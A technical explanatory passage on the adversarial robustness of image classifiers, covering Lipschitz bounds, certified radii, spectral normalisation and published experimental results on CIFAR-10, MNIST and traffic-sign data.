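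The experiments provide a little evidence about attacks from private models. Sitawarin and colleagues could not find enough suitable public models, so they trained some themselves, including one of the 24 on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. The worst-case figures include attacks from these models, so an attacker who trains an ordinary model may gain little over an attacker who downloads one.

An attacker who trains a source model in an unusual way could do much better. When PubDef's training left out the ℓ2 or corruption group, attacks from the missing group cut its accuracy to 60.1% and 56.9% respectively, below the adversarially trained network's accuracy. A private source model trained by a fifth method might have a similar effect, and the defender could not download it to train against.

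The most obvious private source is a second copy of PubDef, since the training method and most of the source models are public. None of the 24 sources was such a copy. For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, an independently trained copy with the same defence was a much more damaging source than an undefended copy. Even if a copy matched that network very closely, the network would still have its white-box robustness of about 46%. PubDef has no comparable white-box robustness to limit the damage.

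## Why a small Lipschitz constant limits an attack

Ensemble adversarial training and PubDef train a network on particular kinds of perturbation, so they can fail when an attacker finds a different kind. A network's Lipschitz constant limits how much its scores can change when the input changes by a given amount, regardless of how the attacker computed the perturbation. If the scores can't change enough for another class to overtake the correct one, no attack of that size can succeed.

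### Global and local constants

The global Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. If L is 3, a change of length 0.1 in the input can change the output by at most 0.3. A local constant at x compares x only with inputs within some distance r of it. It is never larger than the global constant, and it can be much smaller if the function is flat around x and steep elsewhere.

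The Lipschitz constant also depends on the norm used to measure changes to the input. The linear cat-and-dog classifier, with its 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, has an ℓ∞ constant of 100 but an ℓ2 constant of 1, the Euclidean length of its weight vector.

### How the layers' constants multiply

A deep network applies one layer after another. If a layer f has constant L₁ and the next layer g has constant L₂, then

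‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · L₁ · ‖x − x′‖

Repeating this step for every layer shows that the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants.

In the ℓ2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch any input. The layer's bias doesn't affect the constant because it shifts all outputs equally. The same holds for convolutions, which are also linear. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1 because it never moves two numbers further apart. A residual block adds its input to the output of its inner layers, so its constant is at most 1 plus theirs.

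Attention layers, the core of the transformers used for language, are an exception. Their bound grows with the size of the input, so ordinary attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). Brau, Piras and colleagues, in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

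### From margin to certified radius

In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) turned an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant into a guarantee for each image. If the vector of scores F has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most L, and an attacker adds a change δ to the image x, the scores change by at most L·‖δ‖₂ in ℓ2 norm.

The attacker wants to close the gap between the correct class y and some other class j. The most efficient way is to lower the correct score by an amount a and raise the other by the same amount. That moves the score vector by √(a² + a²) = √2·a and closes the gap by 2a. A movement of length L·‖δ‖₂ can therefore close the gap by at most √2·L·‖δ‖₂. The margin is the gap to the strongest rival, so the prediction cannot change as long as

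‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2 · L)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. It remains valid if L is only an upper bound on the true constant, although a looser bound gives a smaller radius.

With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.5/1.414, or 0.354. A network of ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 1.5, has a product bound of 1.5¹⁰ = 57.7, so the same margin gives a radius of about 0.006. Changing one colour value of one pixel by two of its 255 steps would exceed that radius. Ten residual blocks whose inner layers have a constant of 0.5 give the same product bound of 57.7.

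The guarantee is that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that when a network is confidently wrong about an image, the guarantee applies to the wrong prediction.

### Only the ratio matters

Lowering L does not by itself make a network more robust. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by 57.7 lowers the bound for the ten-layer network from 57.7 to 1, but it also lowers the margin from 0.5 to 0.0087. The radius is still 0.006, and every prediction stays the same. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) points out that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of 1 and exactly the same accuracy and robustness.

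A large margin is equally uninformative without L. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but it disappeared within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/(√2 · 0.07), or about 100. A network with a constant of at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

Training therefore has to increase the margin relative to L, which Tsuzuku and colleagues do by adding √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss. The correct class must then outscore every other class by the margin needed to certify a radius of c. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't help, because it also multiplies L, and therefore the added term, by ten.

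### How loose the product bound can be

The product bound is exact only when each layer stretches most in the direction the previous layer stretched most. Otherwise, it can be far too large. Suppose one layer has the matrix diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next has diag(0.5, 2), which does the reverse. Together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4.

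Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how loose the Lipschitz bound was in a small network trained without any Lipschitz penalty. Their upper bound was about 39.9 times the global constant, the global constant was 1.13 times the local one, and actual adversarial perturbations were 1.82 times as long as the local constant implied. Together, these factors made the certified radius roughly an eightieth of the distance at which an attack succeeded. Most of the gap came from bounding the global constant, and very little from using a global constant instead of a local one. The figure of 39.9 may be too high because they estimated the true constants from the steepest gradients they could find, which can only underestimate them.

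Calculating the exact constant is impractical for large networks because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) offers one intermediate option, a bound that is provably tighter than the plain product and quick enough to compute during training, although the calculation becomes slow for very deep networks or many classes.

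### Functions that ReLU networks can only represent with a loose bound

Training a ReLU network to keep its product bound small restricts what it can compute, as Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) showed in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*. Their example is the absolute value |x|, whose slope is never steeper than 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In the ℓ∞ norm, a linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. The layer that produces x and −x has a constant of 1, and the layer that adds the two ReLU outputs has a constant of 2, so the product bound is 2.

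Huster and colleagues proved that no ReLU network can compute |x| with an ℓ∞ product bound below 2. Along any straight line through the input space, they add up the sizes of all the changes in the output's slope and the size of the slope at both ends. This total is at most 2k, where k is the network's ℓ∞ product bound. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2. Each further bend raises this minimum, so a zigzag line with ten bends and slopes of +1 and −1 has a product bound of at least 11, although its true Lipschitz constant is still 1. A classifier whose scores rise and fall many times between images therefore gets much smaller certificates than its true constant would justify.

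The theorem holds only for ℓ∞, although ReLU has a related weakness in ℓ2. The paper extends the theorem to ℓ2 in one sentence by claiming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm, which is false. For example, a matrix with a single column of two ones has a spectral norm of 1.41 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1.

On MNIST, Huster and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units and a penalty on the product bound. A moderate penalty enlarged the certified region. Strengthening the penalty further made the network less accurate on unchanged images and eventually stopped enlarging the region. The same happened on the training images, so the network was underfitting, and adding layers helped only slightly. Bounding the two layers together worked better. That method gives the correct constant of 1 for |x|, but its bound also becomes arbitrarily loose for functions that oscillate.

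Later networks avoid the difficulty by replacing ReLU or adding residual connections. The GroupSort activation function sorts small groups of numbers into descending order. Given x and −x, it puts |x| first and the next layer selects it, so the ℓ∞ product bound is 1. According to Brau and colleagues, Anil and others proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate every Lipschitz function without exceeding its constant. A 2025 paper proved the same for residual networks with ReLU and a constant of 1. These results largely answer the 2018 objection, but only for functions with a single output. It is still unknown whether they extend to a vector of class scores. The GroupSort proof also uses the ℓ∞ norm, so it does not carry over directly to ℓ2 certificates.

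### Certificates in ℓ2 and attacks in ℓ∞

Spectral norms give ℓ2 certificates, but most of the attacks in the earlier sections had ℓ∞ budgets. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so changing every value by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget, gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of √3072 · 8/255 = 1.74. An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of at least 1.74 to rule out every attack within this budget. The radius of 0.354 from the worked example guarantees safety only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 1.6/255.

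This conversion can greatly underestimate the ℓ∞ radius. It is exact for the cat-and-dog classifier, because the weights are all the same size and the worst ℓ2 change therefore alters every pixel equally. That classifier has an ℓ2 constant of 1, so a picture with a score of +1.5 has an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 (the √2 doesn't apply to a single score). Dividing by √10000 = 100 gives the correct ℓ∞ radius of 0.015. But if a classifier uses only one pixel, with a weight of 1, a picture that scores +0.3 has a true radius of 0.3 in both norms, while the conversion gives an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.003.

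One can instead bound the ℓ∞ constant directly. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that this is typically the constant of interest for images. The certificate then has 2·L in the denominator rather than √2·L, because each of two scores can move by the full L·ε. The main obstacle is that the ℓ∞ norm of a layer with n inputs can be √n times its spectral norm, and these factors multiply across layers. Huster and colleagues also found the ℓ∞ penalty difficult to optimise in deeper networks.

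### Whether accuracy requires steep scores

A small global Lipschitz constant is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the example of two training images from different classes and a classifier that switches labels abruptly halfway between them. The slope at the switch is infinite, yet no change shorter than half the distance between the images can alter either one's label. But if two images of different classes lie very close together, the classifier's scores must change steeply between them for it to classify both correctly with a useful margin. Whether accuracy conflicts with a small constant therefore depends on how far apart the classes are.

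Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between images with different labels. In CIFAR-10, the closest two such training images are 0.212 (about 54/255) apart in ℓ∞ distance, and the closest test and training images with different labels are 0.220 apart. Both distances are much larger than 16/255, the furthest apart two images can be if changes of up to 8/255 to each could make them identical. The same was true of three other datasets after a few duplicate or very noisy images were removed.

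They then proved that for such data a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Suppose images from different classes are always at least 2r apart. Give each class i the score

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest image of class i) / r

and choose the class with the lowest score. Moving x by some distance changes its distance to any class by at most that much, so each score has a constant of 1/r. An image of class y has a score of 0 for y and at least 2 for every other class. After a change of length r, the score for y is at most 1 and the others are at least 1. No change shorter than r can therefore alter the prediction. For the CIFAR-10 training set r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

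An earlier team proved that accuracy and robustness conflict for one artificial distribution. Yang and colleagues reply that that distribution's classes overlap, and that the conflict appears only when the attacker can move an image's features by the full distance between the class averages. At the usual attack budgets, the classes in these image datasets don't overlap, and the attacker can't move the features that far.

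Their argument relies on a distance function that nobody has, because it requires the distance to every image that could belong to a class, including images that are not in the training set. Huster and colleagues had proved a similar result two years earlier, and admitted that the function in their proof would probably generalise poorly. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) proved a theorem that supports this doubt. For a training set of any size, they constructed a family of distributions for which a perfectly robust classifier exists and a learning algorithm can find a linear classifier that is always right on unchanged data, but no algorithm can learn an accurate robust one. The sign of a single input number gives the label, so accuracy on unchanged data is easy to achieve. A robust classifier presumably has to rely on the other numbers, and the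 training set does not show how they relate to the label.

Their distributions are artificial, so the theorem does not prove that photographs behave this way, but experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that learning is the difficulty. They measured each network's local constant by searching for the perturbation within the budget that changed the scores most relative to its size. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with robust accuracy measured under ten-step PGD. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. Dropout randomly switches off units during training.

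| Training method | Accuracy on unchanged test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Local constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 425.7 |
| Penalty on the gradient | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13.1 |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% | 8.1 |

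The adversarially trained network withstood the attack on 93.5% of its training images but only 43.5% of test images. It was flexible enough to be robust on the images it had seen, but this robustness did not generalise. By contrast, Huster and colleagues found that a penalty on the global bound held back both training and test results. Dropout helped TRADES but slightly lowered the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent. The evidence supports this only as a possibility, since every robust network in the table was still at least nine percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one on unchanged images.

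The local constant is also an imperfect guide to robustness. The gradient penalty and adversarial training produced similar constants, but adversarial training gave twice the robust accuracy. One likely reason is that the constant does not account for the margin, so two networks with the same constant can have very different ratios of margin to slope.

### The role of the loss

Béthune and colleagues quote the claim by Huster and colleagues that Lipschitz methods suffer from "representational limitations", and argue that the loss function causes much of the problem. They trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, and it reached 99.96% accuracy, so a small constant does not prevent a network from fitting complicated boundaries. This only partly answers Huster and colleagues, who were concerned with how large the certificates can be. A network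 can fit random labels with tiny margins, which make its certificates tiny too. Béthune and colleagues also used GroupSort, so their result does not contradict the theorem about ReLU.

Their argument about the loss is stronger. Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, which for two classes is

log(1 + exp(−τ · s))

Here s is the score, which is positive when the prediction is right, and τ is the temperature, which is 1 by default in most software. The loss never reaches zero, so an ordinary network can always lower it by making its scores larger. Béthune and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant goes to infinity as the loss approaches zero. On MNIST, the spectral norm of a network's weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while its validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. By their rescaling argument, this growth need not reduce robustness, because the margins may grow equally fast.

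A network with a fixed Lipschitz constant cannot enlarge its scores freely, so the temperature τ determines which images training concentrates on. Suppose the network classifies one image correctly, with margin s = +0.35, and another incorrectly, with s = −0.35. At τ = 1, the loss gradients for the two images are in the ratio 0.41 to 0.59, so training works almost as much on enlarging the correct margin as on fixing the mistake. At τ = 20, the ratio is 0.001 to 0.999, and nearly all of the gradient comes from the mistake.

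A high temperature in the loss favours accuracy, while a low one favours large margins. With well-chosen settings, a small network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the default temperature partly caused the poor accuracy of earlier Lipschitz networks. As the temperature approaches zero, training maximises the average certified radius, counting the radius of each misclassified input as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be wrong on almost half of all inputs, even when the classes do not overlap. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, loss settings that gave higher accuracy on unchanged images also gave lower robust accuracy.

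## Spectral normalisation

A network's product bound is small only if its layers have small spectral norms, and ordinary training does little to keep them small. Spectral normalisation limits them by rescaling each layer's weights during training. This requires recalculating every layer's spectral norm after each update, so the calculation must take little compute.

### Power iteration

An exact method would compute all of a matrix's singular values, which takes too long to repeat at every training step. Power iteration finds only the largest, using multiplications by W and its transpose Wᵀ. It starts from a random vector u of length 1 and repeats two steps:

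v = W·u / ‖W·u‖₂

u = Wᵀ·v / ‖Wᵀ·v‖₂

After each round, the estimate of the spectral norm is σ ≈ v · (W·u), the dot product of v with W·u.

Take the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and start from u = (1, 0).

1. Multiplying u by W gives (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8).
2. Multiplying v by Wᵀ gives (5, 4), which has length 6.40, so u = (0.78, 0.62). The estimate after this round is 6.40.
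3. In the next round, W·u is (2.34, 6.25), so v = (0.35, 0.94).
4. Multiplying this v by Wᵀ gives (4.80, 4.68), and the estimate rises to 6.70.

The exact value is √45, or 6.71. This matrix stretches vectors most along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), by that factor, and by only 2.24 at right angles to it. Each round multiplies the diagonal part of u by 45 and the perpendicular part by 5, so the unwanted perpendicular part becomes nine times smaller relative to the diagonal part.

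The estimates approach the true value from below, since u and v both have length 1 and v · (W·u) therefore can't exceed the largest stretch the matrix can produce. Dividing by an estimate that has not converged leaves the spectral norm above 1. For the example matrix, dividing by 6.40 instead of 6.71 leaves a norm of 1.048. Ten such layers would have a product of 1.60, so certified radii calculated with a product of 1 would be 60% larger than the bound supports. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is a safe alternative because it is never smaller than the spectral norm. Here it is 7.07, but for large matrices it can be far too high.

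In training, one round of power iteration per update is usually enough, because the weights change only slightly at each update and the trainer can reuse u from the previous one. Too few rounds can still give a poor estimate. Pan and Mishra (2021), in *Fast Approximate Spectral Normalization for Robust Deep Neural Networks*, object that power iteration can fail if the two largest singular values are equal or if the starting vector has no component in the top direction, but these cases are less of a concern. A tie does no harm because every direction involved gives the same stretch, and a random starting vector almost never misses the top direction completely.

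### Setting, capping or penalising the norm

Miyato and colleagues introduced spectral normalisation in 2018 for generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. Their version replaces W with β·W/σ(W), so the estimated norm always equals the chosen value β.

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, instead used a cap:

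W_SN = W / max(1, σ(W)/β)

The cap shrinks a matrix whose norm exceeds β and leaves any other matrix unchanged. With β = 10, exact normalisation would enlarge the example matrix by a factor of 1.49, while the cap would not change it. With β = 1, both methods divide it by 6.71. Farnia and colleagues found that classifiers trained faster with the cap.

In 2017, Yoshida and Miyato proposed a penalty that adds (λ/2)·Σσ(W_k)² to the training loss, summed over the layers. Pan and Mishra confusingly call this penalty spectral normalisation. It doesn't cap the spectral norms, whose final values depend on λ and on how much large weights reduce the rest of the loss. Dividing a matrix by a number shrinks all its singular values in proportion, but the penalty pushes down only the largest one, until another becomes the largest.

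Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues proposed in 2017, are designed to keep all of a layer's singular values close to 1. Spectral normalisation with β = 1 leaves the example matrix with singular values of 1 and 0.33, so it shrinks some differences between inputs to a third of their size. Ten layers that did this to the same difference would shrink it by a factor of 59,049. If that difference separated two classes, the margin between them would almost disappear. Some later designs use orthogonal layers to avoid this.

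*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares several such methods on small CIFAR-10 networks. The target for each hidden layer was a rescaled spectral norm of 1. Spectral normalisation met the target exactly. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each update, and a soft version of the cap stayed below it, while a method called spectral hammer exceeded it. Spectral normalisation and capping matched the unconstrained baseline's validation loss with a lower Lipschitz bound.

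### Why a reshaped kernel gives the wrong norm

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over the image. This operation is linear, so it can be written as a matrix. For a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 image, that matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns. According to Farnia and colleagues, the method of Miyato and colleagues avoids using it by reshaping the kernel into a much smaller matrix and normalising that.

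The spectral norm of the reshaped kernel measures how strongly the layer can respond to one patch of the image. Patches overlap, so the norm of the whole layer can be larger. Suppose a 3 × 3 kernel has all nine weights equal to 1/3. Written as a single row, it has a spectral norm of √(9 · 1/9) = 1. But on an area where every pixel is 1, each output away from the edges is 9 · 1/3 = 3, so the layer triples the signal there, with each pixel contributing to nine outputs. In general, a k × k kernel that moves one pixel at a time can have a true norm up to k times that of the reshaped kernel.

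Farnia and colleagues measured the error on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with β = 1.6. After normalisation by the earlier method, both reshaped kernels had norms of 1.60, but the convolutions had norms of 7.72 and 7.45. According to the product bound, these two layers could together amplify a perturbation by a factor of up to 57.5, although the intended limit was 2.56.

They run power iteration without building the matrix. Applying the convolution to u is equivalent to multiplying by W, and deep learning software already includes a transposed convolution that is equivalent to multiplying by Wᵀ. Both operations use the layer's actual stride (how far the kernel moves at each step) and padding, which also affect the norm. In their tests, this took at most 11% longer than the earlier method. On CIFAR-10 images perturbed by a multi-step attack, AlexNet reached 60% validation accuracy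 with the corrected norm, compared with 55% with the reshaped kernel.

Pan and Mishra use a Fourier transform instead. For a single-channel convolution with circular padding, the spectral norm is the largest magnitude in the kernel's transform, which is again 3 for the kernel above. They apply the same calculation to fully connected layers, although their theorem covers only convolutions.

### Batch normalisation and skip connections

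Dividing every convolution's weights by the correct spectral norm may still not limit how much the network amplifies changes to its input. Many networks follow each convolution with batch normalisation, which subtracts each channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation and multiplies by a learned scale. After training these numbers are fixed, so batch normalisation is another linear layer with its own spectral norm.

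Batch normalisation can also undo the cap on a convolution's spectral norm. If the cap divides the convolution's weights by ten, the outputs and their standard deviation become ten times smaller. Batch normalisation then divides by this smaller standard deviation, which restores the outputs to their old size. The convolution stays within the cap, but the two layers together amplify perturbations as much as before.

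The thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports this effect in trained networks. Some pairs of convolution and batch normalisation layers had large norms even though the convolutions were within their limit. The thesis therefore limits the norm of each pair as a single operation. Farnia and colleagues left batch normalisation out of their main experiments, but this is not always possible. DLA, one of the networks tested in the thesis, would not train without it at the default settings.

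Skip connections also loosen the bound. A residual block adds its input to the output of its inner layers, so capping those layers at 1 limits the block only to 1 + 1 = 2, and ten successive blocks to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Taking a weighted average instead of a sum can avoid this growth. With equal weights, the block's bound is ½ + ½ = 1.

Inception networks join the outputs of parallel branches. Luo and colleagues prove that the squares of the branches' Lipschitz constants add up, so two branches with constants of 1 have a joint bound of √2. A cap on every layer therefore still limits these networks, but much less tightly than one would guess from β alone.

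### Adding the cap to adversarial training

Farnia and colleagues proposed the cap to narrow the gap between a network's accuracy on attacked training images and on attacked test images. They tested 42 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In ten combinations the training was ordinary, and in 32 it was adversarial, with one of three attacks:

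- the fast gradient method (FGM), the general form of FGSM, which takes one step of the full budget in a stated norm;
- the projected gradient method (PGM), their name for PGD, with 15 steps;
- Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM), which has no fixed budget and instead charges the attacker (λ/2)·‖δ‖² for a change δ.

The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results. All the accuracies are under the attack used in training.

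| Network | Attack | Training images, no cap | Test images, no cap | Training images, cap | Test images, cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | FGM, ℓ2 | 98% | 54% | 93% | 63% |
| AlexNet | PGM, ℓ2 | 99% | 50% | 92% | 62% |
| AlexNet | PGM, ℓ∞ | 99% | 44% | 86% | 54% |
| AlexNet | WRM | 100% | 61% | 76% | 65% |
| Inception | PGM, ℓ2 | 99% | 53% | 100% | 58% |
| ResNet | PGM, ℓ2 | 99% | 49% | 100% | 55% |
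| ResNet | PGM, ℓ∞ | 98% | 44% | 72% | 53% |
| Two hidden layers, fully connected | PGM, ℓ2 | 93% | 35% | 66% | 48% |

Farnia and colleagues report, from unrounded figures, that the cap raised AlexNet's test accuracy by 9 points for FGM, 11 for PGM and 4 for WRM. Across the 32 adversarially trained combinations, test accuracy rose in 27 and stayed the same to the nearest point in the other five. The 20 combinations on CIFAR-10 gained 8 points on average. On MNIST, most networks were already close to their maximum accuracy and gained little. With ordinary training and no attack, the cap raised accuracy in only four of the ten combinations.

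Farnia and colleagues used 500 validation images to choose β from four to six options, one of which was no cap. This made a large loss unlikely, because a harmful cap would probably have done badly in validation. For three of the ordinarily trained networks, they chose no cap.

The cap can help in ways other than preventing overfitting. It lowered AlexNet's training accuracy, as expected if it stops a network from memorising. But the ResNet trained on ℓ2 PGM still fitted all its training images and gained 6 points on test images. For a network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST with FGM, the cap raised training accuracy from 88% to 100% and test accuracy from 88% to 96%. The gap between them grew from zero to 4 points, so the cap must have helped this network learn the training images.

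Other common remedies for overfitting also help. For AlexNet trained on ℓ2 PGM, validation accuracy was 48% with no remedy, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with the cap. The comparison favours the cap somewhat, since Farnia and colleagues tuned β but report only one setting each for dropout and weight decay. The cap added only 5% to the time for PGM training on AlexNet, because most of that time goes into computing the attack.

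The attack sizes are hard to compare with those in other work. The ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 was about 2.44, or 5% of the average image's ℓ2 norm, so that norm was about 48.8. An all-white image with pixel values from 0 to 1 has a norm of only 55.4, so Farnia and colleagues presumably rescaled the images first.

The WRM results are even harder to interpret. If the loss is nearly linear, the best perturbation against a network is the gradient of its loss divided by λ. A flatter loss therefore produces a smaller perturbation, so the same WRM attack may change the inputs of two networks by quite different amounts. In the FGM tests, as in all single-step tests, a network can score well because its gradient points the attack in a poor direction. The PGM gains are the best evidence here for the cap, although a 15-step attack is modest by later standards.

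### The generalisation bound

Farnia and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse a network can do on new attacked images than on the attacked training images. For FGM, leaving out a smaller logarithmic term, it has the form

E_test ≤ E_train(γ) + O( √( (B + ε)² · d² · h · log(dh) · Φ / (γ² · n) ) )

E_test is the error rate on new images under the attack. E_train(γ) is the share of attacked training images that the network misclassifies or classifies correctly by a margin of at most γ. B is the largest possible ℓ2 norm of an image, d the number of layers, h the number of units in each, and n the number of training images. Φ measures the network's capacity and grows with the product of the squared spectral norms. Under attack, Φ contains extra factors that grow with the spectral norms and ε.

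A network that classifies its attacked training images with large margins and has small spectral norms should do nearly as well on new images under the same attack. This is a reason to limit the norms during adversarial training in particular, because the extra factors in Φ shrink with the norms.

The theorem requires a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU, though in the experiments ReLU networks did about as well as networks with a smooth alternative. It also requires the gradient of the loss to be at least a certain length at every point near the data. The proof covers plain stacks of layers, not the skip connections of ResNet or the branches of Inception.

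The bound is also far too loose to predict an error rate. With the constants from the proof filled in, its second term is far above 1 even for the small fully connected networks, and no error rate can exceed 1. Farnia and colleagues report that the cap makes the bound tighter by a factor of about 100 for ordinary training and 100,000 for FGM and PGM, but a bound can improve that much and still be too loose to give any information about the actual error. The bound is useful for suggesting which quantity to limit, and the experiments have to show whether limiting it helps.

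### Fitting random labels

Farnia and colleagues also trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 images with randomly assigned labels, which a network can fit only by memorising each image. Adversarial training with any of the three attacks delayed memorisation only slightly compared with ordinary training, so it does not prevent memorisation on its own.

The cap made both random and true labels much harder for the network to fit. With β chosen by validation, the network still had trouble fitting random labels, but its performance on test images with true labels was at least as good as without the cap. This supports the idea that the cap limits memorisation more than useful learning.

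AlexNet's difficulty fitting random labels does not prove that capped networks cannot memorise, since Béthune and colleagues limited a network to a Lipschitz constant of 1 and it still fit random labels. Some of AlexNet's difficulty may have come from training with a standard loss that rewards large scores, which the cap prevents.

### New images and new attacks

None of this shows that spectral normalisation helps an adversarially trained network against unseen attacks. The generalisation bound assumes that the same attack produces the training and test images. A network could satisfy the bound for FGM with a tiny gap and still fail completely under PGM. Farnia and colleagues also measured each accuracy in the table with the attack used in training. They report no test of a network on an attack other than the one it was trained on.

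Their one relevant experiment used networks without adversarial training, for which every attack is unseen. Spectral normalisation made an ordinarily trained AlexNet more robust to FGM, PGM and WRM. Adversarial training helped more, and the two together helped most. Spectral normalisation does not depend on any attack, so one would hope for it to help against all three, but these attacks are closely related because they all follow the network's own gradient.

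Pan and Mishra tested their penalty on more kinds of attack, again without adversarial training. They trained a VGG16 network to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The table gives its accuracy with ordinary training, with the penalty computed by power iteration, and with their Fourier method.

| Training | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.45% | 61.04% | 45.62% | 40.06% |
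| Penalty, power iteration | 91.72% | 88.25% | 76.31% | 69.30% |
| Penalty, Fourier method | 95.46% | 92.92% | 87.05% | 88.94% |

Pan and Mishra's results may overstate robustness to unseen attacks, even though they include Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, multi-step attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the network. In another experiment, they raised the FGSM budget until accuracy fell below 50%, which for the Fourier method happened only at ε = 0.64. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can already turn every image a uniform grey, so FGSM was missing perturbations that certainly existed. Pan and Mishra did not report results for PGD or any attack adapted to the defence.

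### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A direct modern test would train the same network adversarially with and without spectral normalisation and compare the two versions under AutoAttack. No such test from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist for an ordinary, full-sized classifier, though a small experiment in a paper on another subject would be easy to miss.

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* tests its norm-limited networks under PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack to check how well it limits the norms, not to compare them with modern adversarial training. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* attacks two small CIFAR-10 networks, each with about 45% accuracy on unchanged images. The one with an enforced Lipschitz bound of 15.2 loses accuracy more gradually as the ℓ2 budget grows. This fits the theory, but 45% is very low for CIFAR-10, and robustness is of limited use in a classifier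 that gets most unchanged images wrong.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test under AutoAttack in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*. They used TRADES with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 to train pruned networks, in which 90% or 95% of the weights are zero. They added to the loss a penalty on the logarithm of each layer's squared Frobenius norm, which limits the spectral norm from above. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a large residual network, WideResNet-28-10.

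| Share of weights removed | PGD, no penalty | PGD, penalty | AutoAttack, no penalty | AutoAttack, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55.25% | 57.63% | 49.92% | 54.09% |
| 95% | 51.37% | 56.32% | 45.61% | 53.54% |

The gains are larger under AutoAttack than under PGD. This is encouraging because AutoAttack's stronger and more varied attacks should have removed most of the gain if the penalty had merely made gradients misleading. AutoAttack also includes algorithms that were absent from training, though it uses the same norm and budget.

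The reason the penalty helps is less clear. Feng and colleagues argue that heavy pruning leaves matrices with a large condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, and that their penalty keeps this ratio down. But the Frobenius norm limits only the largest singular value. A matrix with singular values of 1 and 0.001 has a small norm and a condition number of 1,000. The penalty might only help training recover from the pruning, in which case an unpruned network would gain much less. The paper also reports 72.76% accuracy under PGD for a network of this design with 90% of its weights removed. This is 15 points above the figure in the table, and the paper does not explain the difference.

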